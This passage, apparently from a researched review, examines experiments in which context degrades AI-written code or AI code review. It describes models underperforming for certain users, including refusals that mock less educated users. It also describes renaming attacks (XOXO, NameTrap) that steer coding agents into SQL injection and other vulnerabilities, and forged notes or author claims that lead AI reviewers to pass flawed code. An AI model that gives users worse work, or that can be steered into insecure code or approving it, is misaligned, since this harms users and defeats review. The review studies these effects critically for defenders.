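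No published study appears to have repeated CrowdStrike's full set of prompts on a later DeepSeek model. None of these tests included GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4.

### Learned association as an explanation

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code for particular groups. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and the company suggests that training R1 to comply led it to link words such as "Uyghurs" with something negative. Those words would then make the model behave worse in general when they appear in the system prompt, which in a coding task means less secure code. CrowdStrike calls this a possible case of *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow subject makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones.

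Experts quoted by the Washington Post suggested other explanations, including deliberate sabotage under government direction and uneven training data, in which code connected with Tibet is worse than code connected with the United States. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* adds that R1's most secure code was for American clients. That fits the uneven-data explanation but is hard to reconcile with Booz Allen's finding that newer Chinese models did worse for the US government. Distraction is also possible, since a reasoning model may spend effort working out why it matters that a to-do list is for Falun Gong and give less attention to the code.

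Research on emergent misalignment supports one part of CrowdStrike's idea, that a learned tendency can stay hidden until the context triggers it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports on models, including DeepSeek-V3.1, trained on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. The models seemed well behaved in standard tests but gave misaligned answers when the system prompt was about coding. They gave more of these answers when their training had contained more insecure code. But in that experiment, training on code caused bad behaviour in other areas. CrowdStrike proposes the reverse, that political training makes code worse, and nobody has shown this by training a model that way and measuring the quality of its programs.

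One way to test the explanation is to compare a model before and after the stage of training that shapes its opinions. Bladon and Bent (2026) did this for political preferences in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*. They had seven pairs of models choose between countries in matched scenarios. Each pair consisted of a base model, trained only to predict text, and the chat model made from it. The bias arose in the later training, and in six of the seven pairs it shifted towards the developer's own country or region. The same comparison for code would distinguish between two of the rival accounts. The base model should already write worse code for clients in Tibet if uneven data causes the gap, whereas only the chat model should do so if political training causes it.

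Testing whether an unexpected client simply distracts the model requires a different control: clients that are just as surprising as Falun Gong but politically neutral in China. If the model writes equally bad code for a troupe of comedians, politics doesn't explain the flaws. CrowdStrike's list has no such client, and the football club appears only in its follow-up.

A more direct test is to change only the association inside the model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) located an internal feature for alignment with the Chinese government in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models. The researchers turned it up and down and measured the effect on answers to 30 political questions, but not on code.

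Hirundo similarly altered the weights of Qwen3-Coder (the numbers that training sets) to remove the model's alignment with the Communist Party, and all three gaps between customers disappeared. On ten other coding tasks, the altered model built working programs as often as before. Luria concludes that this "proves the vulnerability is in the weights", but there was already little doubt about that because Hirundo ran the model itself. The more interesting claim is that political alignment caused the behaviour. The result supports that explanation over distraction, but to establish it, Hirundo would need to make an equally large but unrelated change to the weights and show that the gaps remain. Because Hirundo sells the alteration, an independent repetition would be especially useful.

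The version of the model also matters in these tests. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed consistently from those of a group of mostly Western models, but the answers from a version of R1 hosted by Amazon did not. If Amazon's version still writes worse code for Uyghurs, that would be strong evidence against the political explanation.

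### Details about the user

Before the DeepSeek study, researchers had asked whether models give worse answers to some kinds of people. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology put short biographies of imaginary users before multiple-choice questions, 817 about common misconceptions and 1,000 from science exams. They compared the answers from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, all now obsolete, with answers given without a biography.

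On the misconception questions, all three models were significantly less accurate for users with little education and for non-native English speakers. The pattern was weaker on the science questions, where Claude did worse for less educated users, Llama did worse only for those who were also non-native speakers, and GPT-4 showed no significant drop. Country mattered less than education. Among highly educated users, Claude did worse for Iranians on both sets of questions but better than its baseline for Chinese users and for an American man. GPT-4 and Llama performed almost the same across countries.

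Part of Claude's drop in accuracy came from open refusals, not subtly flawed answers. Claude declined to answer less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, against 3.6% with no biography. The study counted refusals as incorrect, so they could account for up to 7 points of the lost accuracy. Claude was also condescending or mocking in 44% of its refusals to less educated users. The biographies were also obvious. A model wrote most of them, and the researchers acknowledge that they may be caricatures.

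In later studies, details about the user also changed the output, but in different directions. *Robust or Suggestible?* (2025) tested models on predicting harmful drug reactions. A small medical model, Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, was less accurate for users with postgraduate degrees than for those with little education. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) separated what users say about themselves from how they write. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B refused more often when users stated an identity. When users wrote in African American or Singaporean English without stating an identity, refusals fell to near zero and answers were slightly closer to a reference text.

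Fluency may have a larger effect than identity. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, made about 191,000 variants of real requests for writing help and ran them on 34 open models. The models didn't copy users' spelling mistakes, but they mirrored weak vocabulary and organisation, and the least fluent requests got substantially worse answers than the most fluent. Badly organised requests are also harder to understand, so the experiment varied more than who was asking.

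*When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues, September 2026) is the study closest to CrowdStrike's. It gave two models 1,055 programming puzzles, once with no description of the developer and once with each of 18 descriptions that varied the developer's nationality, gender and experience. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 67.6% of the puzzles with no description and 66.0% on average with one. All 18 descriptions gave a lower score, but each was compared with the same single run, so if that run was slightly lucky, all 18 would look worse. Only one difference, a drop of 3.6 points for a junior non-binary developer from India, was significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

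GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, instead did better with a description. It solved 36.7% of the puzzles without one and 41.2% on average with one, and all 18 differences were significant. But the model often ran out of space before finishing an answer, which happened on 275 of the 1,055 puzzles without a description and on about 203 with one. The published rates count unfinished answers as wrong. Among finished answers, the rates are 49.6% and 51.0%, so most of the apparent benefit came from the model finishing more often.

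The averages also hide many changes on individual puzzles, as they did with irrelevant text. For a senior male developer from Spain, Gemini scored almost the same as with no description. Yet the published figures imply that it failed 57 puzzles it had solved without the description and solved 55 it had failed. With only one run per puzzle, nobody can tell how many of those 112 changes came from the description and how many from randomness.

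Gupta and colleagues found no pattern in security flaws. An automatic scanner flagged 40 minor issues in about 20,000 programs from Gemini and 916 in about 16,000 from GPT-OSS-120B. The issues were spread across all the descriptions of who the code was for. This is weak evidence of safety because a puzzle about sorting numbers, unlike CrowdStrike's tasks, offers few chances to write a security hole.

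### What an attacker would gain

None of these experiments involved an attacker. The researchers wrote the system prompts, and only Hirundo went on to break into the resulting software. In practice the client's name would usually be in the context already, because the client or its contractor put it there. The context would be innocuous only in the sense that nobody had tampered with it. An adversary of Tibetan organisations could exploit this without planting anything, just by knowing that such organisations receive somewhat weaker code and looking for the vulnerabilities.

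To use the effect against anyone else, an attacker would have to insert a false client into the model's context or change what the model associates with the real one. A hospital in Ohio would have reason to question project files that describe a control system in Tibet. Changing the model's associations requires interfering with its training, as in the experiments on data poisoning.

Either way, the attacker has no control over any particular program. At CrowdStrike's rates, a client in Tibet who ordered 1,000 programs for control systems would get 272 vulnerable ones, against 228 for a client whose location the prompt left out. Mentioning Tibet doesn't determine which programs are vulnerable or what the flaws are, and no one can tell from the averages whether it caused any particular flaw. CrowdStrike likewise says that such words make R1's code less secure in the long-term average, not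 every time. An attacker who can examine hundreds of a victim's programs might find the extra 44 vulnerable ones useful, but the 228 expected without any mention of Tibet would be just as useful.

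## Experiments that search for harmful changes to surrounding code

An attacker who adds an irrelevant sentence or a false client to a model's context can't choose which piece of work the addition will spoil. The attacker could get around this by trying many changes on a copy of the victim's setup and keeping one that produces a flaw in the task that matters. *XOXO*, the source of the example of the missing line-break check, is the closest published test of this kind of search. Štorek and colleagues, at Columbia and Stanford, first posted it in 2025 and published the final version at the ACL conference in July 2026.

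### The attacker and the change

The attacker in *XOXO* is a malicious contributor to a shared project. This person can see what a colleague will build next in the project's list of planned features, and can use the assistant's network traffic to work out which code it will send to the model. Štorek and colleagues argue that copying the victim's setup is feasible because organisations usually settle on a few assistants and models. Someone with permission to change the project could also add a vulnerability directly, but a renaming has the advantage that a colleague's assistant writes the flaw under the colleague's name.

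A renaming looks legitimate because programmers rename things all the time and the program still passes its tests. The changes in *XOXO* were also small, and the researchers had to change only one name, usually in one place, to make GPT 4.1 write vulnerable code. They report scores above 98 out of 100 on CodeBLEU, which measures how similar two pieces of code are. But changing one name in a long passage gives a high score whatever the new name is. CodeBLEU therefore can't show whether a colleague would accept the new names, which came from other people's public code and might not fit.

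Most names in a program are arbitrary labels to a computer, but a language model reads them as words that affect its predictions. This makes the model vulnerable to harmful name changes. However, Štorek and colleagues point out that removing descriptive names could make a model's code much worse, because models also rely on names to understand what code is for.

### Results on eight models

Each model wrote short Python functions, with three solved problems from the same benchmark as context. The researchers tested for bugs with two standard sets of exercises, HumanEval+ (164 problems) and MBPP+ (378), and for vulnerabilities with the security benchmark CWEval. They attacked only tasks that the model had originally got right, and set the temperature to zero.

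The average attack success rate was 83.67% for bugs and 52.26% for vulnerabilities. The two commercial models, GPT 4.1 from April 2025 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 from October 2024, differed from each other mainly on MBPP+.

| | GPT 4.1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | Six open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs, HumanEval+ | 81.8% | 92.0% | 43.5–97.1% |
| Bugs, MBPP+ | 40.7% | 98.4% | 73.2–99.9% |
| Vulnerabilities | 50% | 40% | 23.1–66.7% |
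| Average queries per bug attack | 150 and 233 | 145 and 75 | 20–501 |
| Average queries per vulnerability attack | 4,144 | 4,690 | 2,927–5,927 |

The vulnerability percentages come from very few tasks. All the models' scores on CWEval without an attack are multiples of 4%, which fits a benchmark of 25 tasks. GPT 4.1 passed 48%, or 12 tasks, so its vulnerability percentage of 50% means the attack succeeded on 6 of them. Claude passed 10, and the attack succeeded on 4. The 95% confidence intervals are therefore wide, from 21% to 79% for GPT 4.1 and from 12% to 74% for Claude.

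In absolute terms, thousands of queries per task raised the number of tasks that GPT 4.1 failed from 13 to 19.

### Bugs that pass most tests

Many of the bugs were small. For 48.72% of the HumanEval+ problems and 22.64% of the MBPP+ problems, at least one of the eight attacked models wrote faulty code that still passed more than 90% of the tests. Because these percentages combine results from all eight models, the figure for any single model must usually be lower. For instance, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B wrote code that failed exactly one test for 22 of the 542 tasks in the two benchmarks.

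The researchers' example comes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2. The task is to differentiate a polynomial written as a list of coefficients, so that [3, 1, 2, 4, 5] stands for 3 + x + 2x² + 4x³ + 5x⁴. The function should multiply each coefficient by its power of x and drop the first one:

[1×1, 2×2, 4×3, 5×4] = [1, 4, 12, 20]

After the attack, Claude's function still did this correctly for lists of two or more numbers. But it began with a special rule for shorter lists, and that rule gave the wrong answer for a list with one number. The list [3] stands for the constant 3, whose derivative is zero. The benchmark's correct answer is an empty list, because dropping the only coefficient leaves nothing. The rest of the function would have returned an empty list without the special rule.

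The rule probably returned [0], which is also a reasonable way to write zero. A reviewer could easily miss this bug, and might not agree that it is one. It is hard to see how an attacker would benefit from it. The bug experiments are therefore good evidence that renaming can cause subtle errors, but not that attackers could exploit those errors.

### Missing and weakened checks

The vulnerability experiments are better evidence on that point, because a successful attack had to leave the code working but insecure. Across all the models, the attacks produced 17 types of vulnerability. In each of the three cases that Štorek and colleagues describe in detail, the model left out or weakened a precaution instead of adding anything suspicious.

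In one case, GPT 4.1 had to write a function that redirects visitors only to pages on a given domain. Its original code accepted "example.com" or any address ending in ".example.com". After the attack, the code accepted any address ending in "example.com", including "attackerswebsiteexample.com", a different domain that anyone could register. In another case, Claude had to write code that greets users by name on a web page. The original code converted special characters in the name so that a browser would display them as plain text. After the attack, the code inserted the name unchanged, so a user could put a working script on the page by entering it as their name.

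The flaws are subtle and exploitable, and programmers make the same mistakes when no attacker is involved. These flaws fit the claim better than any result from the experiments with irrelevant text.

### How rare harmful renamings are

Roughly one in 12,000 renamings led Claude to produce a vulnerability. The researchers used only unguided search on Claude, so each query tested about one renaming. They averaged 4,690 queries on each of ten tasks, or 46,900 in total, and found 4 vulnerabilities. Bugs were much more common, at about one for every 160 renamings on HumanEval+ and one for every 76 on MBPP+. These are averages over easy and hard targets, and harmful renamings may be far more common on some tasks than others.

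When the effect is this rare, randomness could explain some of it. Štorek and colleagues note that Anthropic doesn't guarantee identical answers from Claude even at temperature zero. Claude might also have written a few vulnerable functions if they had sent it the original context 46,900 times, but they don't report trying this.

The same problem is worse in their test at temperature 1, where a model's answers vary a lot. The attack success rate for vulnerabilities on Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B rose from below 30% to 82.5%, and the researchers conclude that higher temperatures make the attack easier. But each attack used 1,456 queries on average, and at that temperature a model given the same prompt that many times would sometimes leave out a check anyway. Without a control that repeats the unchanged prompt, nobody can tell how much the renaming contributed.

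### Guided and unguided search

On the six open models, the researchers compared trying renamings blindly with using feedback from the model to decide what to try next. Feedback raised the success rate for bugs by at most 8.8 points. For vulnerabilities, it raised the rate slightly on five models and lowered it slightly on the sixth, and most of these differences were no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

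An attacker therefore needs patience more than skill. Harmful renamings also seem to be scattered among ordinary ones, so finding one doesn't take an expert. We would expect this if a renaming matters only when the model gives two continuations nearly equal probability. Programmers must sometimes choose a harmful name by accident, which makes it easier for an attacker to deny intent. But if nothing about a name predicts its effect, the attacker learns little from one success and has to search again for the next target.

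### Whether a renaming works outside the search

Štorek and colleagues gave every problem a different, randomly chosen context, and argue that the attack therefore doesn't depend on one favourable context. This shows that a search can succeed in many contexts, but not that a renaming found in one context works in another. An attacker would need it to if the victim edited a file after the search.

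The wording of the request may also have helped the attack. The prompt told each model to match the naming conventions and style of the surrounding functions, reuse those functions if possible, and pay attention to global variables. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, tested a similar instruction on coding agents. They varied whether a project's existing code was secure or insecure, and measured how often new code was secure. On C and C++ tasks, telling agents to follow the existing style widened the gap between secure and insecure projects for all five models, from 49 to 55 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. The context in these tests contained real vulnerabilities rather than odd names, but the result suggests that the surrounding code influenced the models in *XOXO* more than it would have after a plain request.

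The demonstration on GitHub Copilot didn't rely on that prompt. In it, a developer asked Copilot to add a search feature to a small web application. Copilot normally used the web framework's built-in protections. After the researchers renamed one shared variable, it put the visitor's search text directly into a database command, which let visitors type in their own database commands (an SQL injection). This happened consistently over multiple sessions, and still happened after the researchers moved the variable to another file.

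This is the best evidence that a renaming can work in a real product, but it is a single case. The variable also concerned how the application queried its database, so its name was clearly relevant to the task, unlike the names in the benchmark experiments. The researchers reported the problem to GitHub and believe that GitHub fixed this attack before they submitted the paper. They don't say what GitHub changed, and blocking one example wouldn't stop other names from affecting the model.

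### Retraining as a remedy

*Adversarial fine-tuning* means training a model further on examples of an attack so that it learns to resist them. Štorek and colleagues found that the attack success rate stayed above 87% after this training, and called it ineffective. However, they retrained three models that only label code as defective or not. These models are much smaller than the eight that wrote code, none of which they retrained.

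| Small model | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 93.2% | 99.4% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 94.1% | 99.9% |
| CodeT5+ 110M | 97.8% | 87.4% |

These models were weak to begin with. They labelled only about 62% of the code correctly on a task with two possible answers, so many of their correct labels were probably close to guesses that a small change could reverse. The researchers suspect that the models' size explains part of the result. No one has tested whether retraining would protect a large model that writes code, and the researchers only suggested provenance tracking, which records where each piece of context came from.

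### Finding text for a chosen behaviour

*XOXO* counted any vulnerability in the target function as a success. Causing a particular behaviour with text that reads naturally is harder. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, June 2025) is a benchmark that measures how hard. One part tested whether automatic methods could find the trigger in small backdoored models when told only which behaviour it causes. These methods could look inside the model, which an attacker can't do with a commercial model.

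The better method found trigger passwords of one token in 5.1% of cases and never found passwords of two or three tokens. The researchers explain that the search gets no sign of progress until it has the whole password. The method also never found the trigger for a model that gave wrong answers when the context suggested an audit.

When the researchers instead gave the method a detector trained on known examples of the audit trigger, the method produced the behaviour nearly 100% of the time. The difficulty was therefore knowing what to look for. An attacker would usually have no known examples to train a detector on, because nobody has put a backdoor in the victim's model.

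Another part of *ContextBench* tested methods for rewriting one sentence of a story so that a model would predict a different word later. GPT-4o did best, without access to the model's internals. But it was given the desired word, and a sentence that leads naturally to a known word is easy to write and easy for a reader to understand. As with the misleading medical statements, the text that steered a model most reliably was obviously connected to the result.

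*ContextBench* required the methods to find the original trigger, while an attacker could use any text that works, so the test is stricter in one respect than what an attacker faces. In some cases the methods produced the behaviour without the trigger, for example by switching the model to a different question. The models tested are also old and small (Gemma 2 and Llama 2), and better search methods may exist by now.

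### Coding agents of 2026

A coding agent reads many files, runs tests and revises its work, so a single odd name might matter less than it did for the models in *XOXO*. In *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (August 2026), Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues measured how much harm random changes do. They rewrote parts of real projects without changing what the code did, then had agents try to fix each of 54 known problems 20 times in the original project and once in each of 20 rewritten versions. They tested Claude Opus 4.5 and three Chinese models (Qwen 3.6-27B, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5), each in two agent programs.

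Unlike *XOXO*, the study separates the effect of the rewriting from ordinary randomness, by including repeated runs on the original. The success rate fell by 2.1 points on average, and by 6.7 points in the worst case, Claude Opus 4.5 in one of the agent programs. Three tasks accounted for about two thirds of that 6.7-point drop. The fall was statistically significant in 6 of 16 combinations of model, agent program and benchmark. Random changes therefore do little harm on average to agents like these, and the harm is concentrated in a few tasks that nobody could have identified in advance. Mahmud and colleagues didn't search for the worst changes, and they counted failed repairs, not security flaws.

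In *NameTrap* (October 2026), Chang, Chen and colleagues renamed variables and functions in Python files to steer agents towards one of four kinds of vulnerability. Six agents, all running a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5, then filled in missing code in those files. On average, they wrote the intended vulnerability in 31.1% of attempts, compared with 11.8% when the names were random and 6.6% when they were neutral.

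The rate for unaltered files was 0% only because the researchers kept just the files where the agent had avoided the vulnerability in all ten trial runs. A file with a true rate of 10% would pass that screening about a third of the time (0.9¹⁰ is 0.35) and then show the vulnerability in about 10% of later runs. Neutral names are a better baseline, and the rise from 6.6% to 31.1% is still large. It took at most ten rounds of renaming per file, rather than thousands of queries. These results are stronger evidence than *XOXO* that an attacker can choose the kind of flaw.

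However, the flaws weren't subtle. An attempt counted as successful if either of two free scanning tools, Bandit and Semgrep, flagged the new code, so a developer who ran both on the agent's work would have caught every one of these flaws. Chang and colleagues stress that seven analysis tools found none of the intended vulnerabilities in the renamed files, but those files contained no vulnerable code. The researchers also didn't check whether the agents' code worked or whether anyone could exploit it.

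The altered files often worked on models other than the one used to prepare them, but the results were unpredictable. Files prepared with GPT-5.4-mini in the Codex agent led to one type of vulnerability in 10% of attempts on that model, 85% on DeepSeek V4 Flash and none on the smallest Qwen model. The same study reports a success rate of only 2.1% for *XOXO* on its targets. That is lower than the rate for random names, so the comparison may reflect how the researchers set up *XOXO* more than how well it can work.

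Most of the models in *NameTrap* are small. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the intended flaw in 5% to 12% of attempts, depending on which of three agents it ran in. Qwen wrote it in 7% to 18% of attempts in the same agents when the names were random. The study has no random-name control for GPT-5.4-mini, so it isn't clear that the chosen names had any effect on that model.

On larger models, the strongest results come from context that is itself insecure. In the C and C++ tasks, Sun and colleagues had agents fill in missing code while similar code elsewhere in the project was either secure or insecure. GPT-5.6 Sol's code avoided the known vulnerability in 91% of runs when the similar code was secure and 42% when it was insecure. The average gap over five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, was 35.4 percentage points. When the existing code was insecure in a way that didn't apply to the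 new task, the effect was small and inconsistent. Old vulnerabilities are common in real projects, so their presence doesn't suggest an attacker. But unlike a harmless renaming, they are flaws that a reviewer can find and has reason to fix.

Equivalent changes can also affect a model that reviews code instead of writing it. In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (October 2026), Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues made ordinary-looking edits to programs with known vulnerabilities and asked agents to find the vulnerabilities. The average success rate across seven models, including Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Sol, fell from 32.8% to 19.1%. Part of this fall may come from the choice of programs, because the researchers used only those in which GPT-5.6 Sol had already found the vulnerability. The original versions therefore happened to suit that model, and almost any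 edit would tend to make them suit it less. That would also explain why making some of the edits in reverse lowered success too. Simple renaming was much less effective once an agent knew about it and could rewrite the code first.

No published study appears to have used a search like the one in *XOXO* to find changes to surrounding code that make GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4 write working but insecure code.

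## Experiments with false assurances given to AI reviewers

A flaw does damage only if the reviewer also misses it. In the invented example of the company with 1,000 functions, the altered file left 50 without a necessary check. A reviewer that catches 90% of these lets 5 through. If something in the reviewer's context lowers that rate to 70%, 15 of the same 50 get through.

The reviewer is increasingly a language model too. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry report that one in seven pull requests (proposed changes to a project) involved AI review by late 2025. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) notes that two popular tools, PR-Agent and CodeRabbit, show the model the contributor's title and description along with the code. Someone who submits flawed code can therefore also supply reassuring text about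 it.

### Notes from an analysis tool

Many teams give an AI reviewer the output of a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. In October 2026, Liu and Gao's *Trusting the Tool* tested what happens when that output is wrong. It used 916 pairs of C and C++ functions, each with a function containing a known vulnerability and its repaired version. In 16,572 audits, eleven model configurations judged whether functions were vulnerable. Some of the notes supplied with the code were true, while others gave a false assurance that a missing check was present or a false warning that an existing check was missing. One false assurance cited a line as the check when that line only returned an error code.

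Liu and Gao compared false notes with true notes about the same operations in the same function, so that both drew the model's attention to the same code and only the claim differed. Comparing false notes with no notes would mix the effect of the claim with the effect of drawing attention to that code.

False assurances lowered the share of vulnerable functions that DeepSeek's deepseek-chat detected from 75% to 64%. It missed ten functions that it had caught with true notes and caught one that it had missed with them. Detection also fell significantly for four of seven newer models, by 13 to 19 points, and fell most for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, and they raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%.

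This may be because the models checked alarms more readily than assurances. In their answers, they typically responded to an alarm by going to the line in question, finding the check and calling the note mistaken. After an assurance, they more often repeated the claim and moved on. Kimi K3 disputed 61% of the false alarms but only 24% of the false assurances. When a separate call asked deepseek-chat to verify each claim, it refuted about three quarters of the false assurances, so the models weren't simply unable to see the problem.

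To measure the difference between the two kinds of false note, Liu and Gao calculated

A = [P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true note)] − [P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true note)]

where the first bracket covers vulnerable functions and the second covers repaired ones. If models followed both kinds of false note equally, A would be zero. They fixed this test before running the seven newer models, and the average was 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.24.

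The result is solid, but the fall of "up to 19 points" probably overstates what an attacker would gain. On a vulnerable function, the true note correctly warns that something is missing, so replacing it with a false one removes a useful warning as well as adding a false assurance. For deepseek-chat, true notes raised detection of vulnerable functions by about 6 points compared with no notes, though this gain wasn't significant. Perhaps half of its 11-point fall therefore came from losing the warning. Liu and Gao didn't run the seven newer models without notes, so nobody can make the same correction for them.

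The largest falls came from comparisons that used at most 83 vulnerable functions each. When Liu and Gao pooled all the sets they tested, deepseek-chat and Alibaba's qwen-plus each lost 8 points. All the models came from four Chinese companies, and most ran with reasoning turned off.

### Less willing or less able

A reviewer that flags all code catches every vulnerability, even if it can't tell vulnerable code from sound code. A fall in detection can therefore mean that the reviewer has become less able to tell the two apart, or just that it has become less willing to flag code in general. Finding out which requires testing it on sound code as well.

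In June 2026, Shahriar and colleagues tested eight models on 435 pairs of C and C++ functions, keeping the code the same and changing a sentence or two in the request. Some versions said the author was a senior security engineer or a new junior developer. Others mentioned the consequences of false alarms or of missed vulnerabilities, or said that an earlier analysis had found the code safe or vulnerable. Mentioning the consequences of false alarms had the largest effect, as the table shows for four models.

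| Model | Vulnerable code flagged, neutral request | Repaired code flagged, neutral request | Vulnerable code flagged, cost mentioned | Repaired code flagged, cost mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 90.1% | 86.0% | 69.1% | 67.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 63.4% | 53.5% | 48.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 32.6% | 27.9% | 20.5% | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.2% | 49.4% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

GPT 5.2 flagged 21 percentage points less of the vulnerable code, but also 19 points less of the repaired code. The difference between its two rates, a rough measure of ability, fell from 4 points to 2. Llama's rose from 3 to 4. In samples of this size, changes of a few points in this difference could easily be due to chance. Across all models and contexts on these pairs, each extra point of detection came with 0.99 points of false alarms. The contexts therefore mostly changed how readily the models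 flagged code.

Defenders need to know whether a reviewer has become less willing to flag flaws or less able to find them. A team can offset lower willingness by asking for a stricter review, which also raises more false alarms, but this won't restore lost ability. The distinction matters less to an attacker, who needs only one change to go unflagged. A less willing reviewer also raises fewer false alarms, so developers may see its lower willingness as an improvement.

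The other contexts had less consistent effects. Naming a senior security engineer as the author lowered Llama 3.3's detection rate from 52% to 38%, but raised GPT 5.2's from 90% to 94%. Naming any author raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate by about 10 points. An attacker who invented an impressive author could therefore make detection more likely. Saying that an earlier analysis had found the code safe lowered Claude's rate by 12 points and left GPT 5.2's unchanged. The milder statement that the code had passed its checks lowered Claude's rate by only 2 points.

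The study's headline figures look larger because they measure something other than the share of detections that reassurance removed. Its average "susceptibility" of 33.2% for framing is the difference in detection rates between a reassuring and an alarming context, divided by the neutral detection rate.

In a simulated review tool, Shahriar and colleagues also gave models forged details about the author, the change and earlier checks, all at once. Claude then judged safe 16% of the vulnerable functions it had flagged without these details. The rate was 33% for GPT 5.2, 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 75% to 97% for the five open models. The study compared these results only with reviews of code that had no accompanying details, so it did not test whether honest details of the same kind would also have changed some verdicts.

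### Flags raised for the wrong reason

A model can flag a vulnerable file without finding the vulnerability. Alexopoulos and colleagues checked for this by reading six models' explanations for files with known vulnerabilities. With a neutral request, Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 97.4% of the vulnerable files, but its explanations identified the real vulnerability in only 42.4% of those it flagged. When told firmly that the file had no vulnerability of the relevant type, it flagged 75.5% and identified the real vulnerability in 58.5% of those.

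Multiplying the two rates gives the share of vulnerabilities the model actually found.

| Model | Flagged and correctly explained, neutral request | Flagged and correctly explained, false assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 52% | 55% |

On balance, the false assurance removed only mistaken flags, so a fall in the detection rate doesn't show that the model stopped recognising vulnerabilities it had understood. The mistaken flags could still have protected the project, because a developer who investigates the wrong complaint may notice the real flaw. Weaker models, however, lost real findings. GPT-4o-mini, released in 2024, went from flagging 240 of the 247 vulnerable files to flagging 9, 8 of which it explained correctly.

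Blunt claims had even less effect on complete review products. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, a 2025 paper on language models that grade code, defined several types of misleading comment, such as claims that an expert wrote the code or that it is correct. Alexopoulos and colleagues adapted three of these types and tried them on Claude Code and CodeRabbit, using changes that reintroduced 33 known vulnerabilities. In 264 tests, the claims turned a rejection into an approval once, and the reviewer rejected that change in all five repeats of the test. Some claims backfired by making the reviewer suspicious. The researchers had far more success when they repeatedly revised the descriptions of the changes against a copy of the reviewer. The revised descriptions got 32 of the 33 changes approved, but removing the descriptions and comments reversed most of those approvals.

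### A null result and what it could miss

*LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, February 2026) reported that misleading comments had no significant effect on vulnerability detection by any of eight models. Thornton wrote 100 short programs with one vulnerability each, and had the models review each program both without comments and with comments saying that a security team had approved the code. Claude Opus 4.6 detected 95% of the vulnerabilities without the comments and 94% with them. GPT-5.2 went from 93.0% to 91.9%, Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 91.9%, and DeepSeek's model improved from 89% to 93%. Thornton also tried more elaborate comments on 30 of the programs, and they were no more effective at misleading the models.

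A sample of 100 can miss a moderate effect. The test Thornton used, McNemar's test, looks only at the programs whose result changed. If the comments cause b new misses and no new detections, then

p = 2 × (1/2)^b

Five new misses give p = 0.063 and six give p = 0.031, so at least six are needed for significance at the usual 0.05 level. If the comments made a model miss an additional 5% of such programs, a sample of 100 would contain six or more new misses only about 38% of the time. If they made it miss an additional 8%, the chance would be about 82%. These are best cases, because any new detections make a loss harder to establish. On Llama 3.3 70B, 23 results changed in one direction or the other, so a net loss would have had to be at least 11 programs to be significant.

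Thornton treats a loss of 5 points as the smallest that matters in practice, and most of the eight tests would probably have missed a loss of that size. But across the five commercial models combined, the comments caused 14 new misses and 13 new detections in 473 comparisons. This makes an average loss of more than 2 or 3 points unlikely for these models, even after accounting for their all reviewing the same programs.

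The difficulty of the code may explain much of the disagreement with the other studies. Thornton's programs were mostly 15 to 60 lines long, and a static analyser could detect every vulnerability in them. Shahriar and colleagues used functions from real projects, and found that an author's reputation changed detection by an average of 17 points for vulnerabilities that require following a program's logic, compared with 9 points for those with a recognisable pattern. They suggest that the harder cases are closer calls. If so, reassuring context is better at hiding subtle flaws, the kind that matter for the claim, than obvious ones.

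Thornton's scoring could also hide an effect. A program counted any answer containing a keyword for the vulnerability as a detection, so it might have counted an answer that merely repeated the misleading comment. A check of 14 answers to the more elaborate comments found one such case. Thornton didn't test sound code, so the study can't show whether the comments changed the models' willingness to flag it.

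All these results come from models older than the current generation, which includes GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 4.

### Which of these contexts are innocuous

A false assurance about a particular line contains no instruction to do worse, and it could have an ordinary cause, such as a faulty tool or an outdated comment. But anyone who reads the line can see that the assurance is wrong and ask who wrote it, whereas an irrelevant fact about cats gives an investigator no such lead. False assurances are therefore innocuous only in a weak sense, and they are less deniable when they are specific enough to check. The comments in Thornton's main test do not meet the definition of innocuous context at all, because they also included an instruction not to report the vulnerability.

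Forged identities and invented test results are also lies that someone can expose. An attacker who has a real reputation, or whose code did pass some checks, can honestly say so. Such context is fully innocuous, but its effects on the commercial models were small or the opposite of what an attacker would want.

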